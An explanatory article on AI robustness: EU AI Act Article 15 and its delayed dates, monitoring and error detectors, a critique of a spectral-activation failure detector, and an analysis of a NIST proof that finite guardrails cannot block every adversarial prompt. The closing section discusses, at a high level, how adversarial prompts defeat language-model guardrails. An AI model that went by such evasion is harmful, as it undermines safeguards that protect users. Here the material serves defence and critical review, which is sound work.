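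The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and developers must state its accuracy in the instructions. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backups. The article's cybersecurity rules cover deliberate attacks and require measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

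Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation radius, test or minimum score, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the legal terms with machine learning research, and interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. Until there are agreed standards, developers cannot be sure how much resilience is enough.

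Lawmakers postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, partly because of the lack of standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to the runway system, because aviation has its own safety law. The regulation requires officials to take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

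### Watching the system in use

After release, the inputs may drift from the test data. Pandey advises engineers to track inputs, predictions and the results that matter to the business, to set alert levels in advance, and to make one person responsible. This monitoring can reveal that a model is getting worse, but usually only after it has made mistakes.

A detector that checks each input can act sooner. It may use the softmax score or the input's distance from the training data. If the score is below a chosen threshold, or the distance is above one, the system abstains and a person or a backup system takes over.

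Suppose a network gets 94% of 10,000 inputs right, and a detector flags 80% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. The detector catches 480 of the 600 errors but also flags 940 correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining inputs rises to 98.6%, while 14% of all inputs go to the backup. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but send more inputs to the backup.

Some researchers look for signs of error inside the network. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) recorded the activations at five points in a 50-layer ResNet that was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10. The method treats the activations as signals, like sound waves, and extracts their frequencies, patterns at several scales and simple statistics such as the variance. A much smaller network then learns to predict from these features whether the ResNet's answer is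 wrong.

AUROC, the usual score for such a detector, is the chance that the detector ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct answer, so guessing gives 50%. Over three training runs with different random starts, the detector averaged 79.0%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one did no better than guessing. With an 18-layer ResNet, the detector scored only 51.9%.

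The comparison with older methods is doubtful. The softmax score reached only 50.5% in this experiment, but Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported about 93% for it on CIFAR-10 in 2016, with a different network. Such a low baseline suggests a problem with the set-up. Arunan J also took the detector's training and test examples from the same validation set and doesn't say whether they were kept separate, so the detector may have been tested on some of the examples it was trained on.

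The method's proposed explanation has little support either. Arunan J proposes that a network's activations change more abruptly from layer to layer when it makes a mistake. The measured change averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, but both groups varied by about 1, so this measure alone would hardly separate them. Removing the frequency features even raised the detector's score from 90.9% to 95.8%, though the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

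Detectors can fail under distribution shift for the same reason as the networks they monitor. Engineers choose a detector's threshold on familiar data, and fog or a new camera may change its scores in ways unrelated to errors. The detector may then flag everything, or accept wrong answers with high confidence. Arunan J trained the detector partly on rotated, noisy and attacked images but reported scores only for ordinary mistakes, so the results do not show how well it would work after a shift. Engineers should therefore test a detector under each expected change, as they do the network. An attacker who knows about the detector may also try to fool both at once.

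### A proof about guardrails

Once a language model is in public use, some people deliberately look for its failures. Developers protect it with guardrails, which are rules and filters meant to block forbidden requests. Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem showed that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends the theorem to guardrails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, presents the new result as proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

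The first version of the proof assumes that prompts can have any length and that computation is unlimited. It treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.

Vassilev then considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

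A program could search all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n down takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits. If this program output a prompt, the statement would be false for that prompt, because a program much shorter than a million bits would have produced it. The checker accepts only true statements, so it can never accept this one for any prompt, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

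The proof shows that the checker must miss some truths about the length of programs, but not that it must miss truths about whether a prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the proof, so the proof alone does not establish that any harmful prompt gets through. A finite guardrail can stop every attack by blocking every prompt, so that conclusion can hold for all guardrails only if they must also let useful prompts through.

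The second version covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and in principle a table could list the right decision for each one. That table would be too large to build, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Vassilev's proof for this version also has two cases, and in one of them the statement about programs is false, so the checker is right to reject it.

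Even if some prompt can always defeat the guardrails, how hard it is to find and how likely someone is to type it can differ between systems. An attacker might need ten attempts against one system and ten years against another. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding such a prompt, so defenders can still make attacks harder.

NIST concludes that developers should give up "one and done" security. Vassilev recommends that they keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. This is good advice, because a one-off approval can cover only the attacks that testers tried beforehand, though the repeated success of adaptive attacks against published defences supports it better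 than the theorem does.
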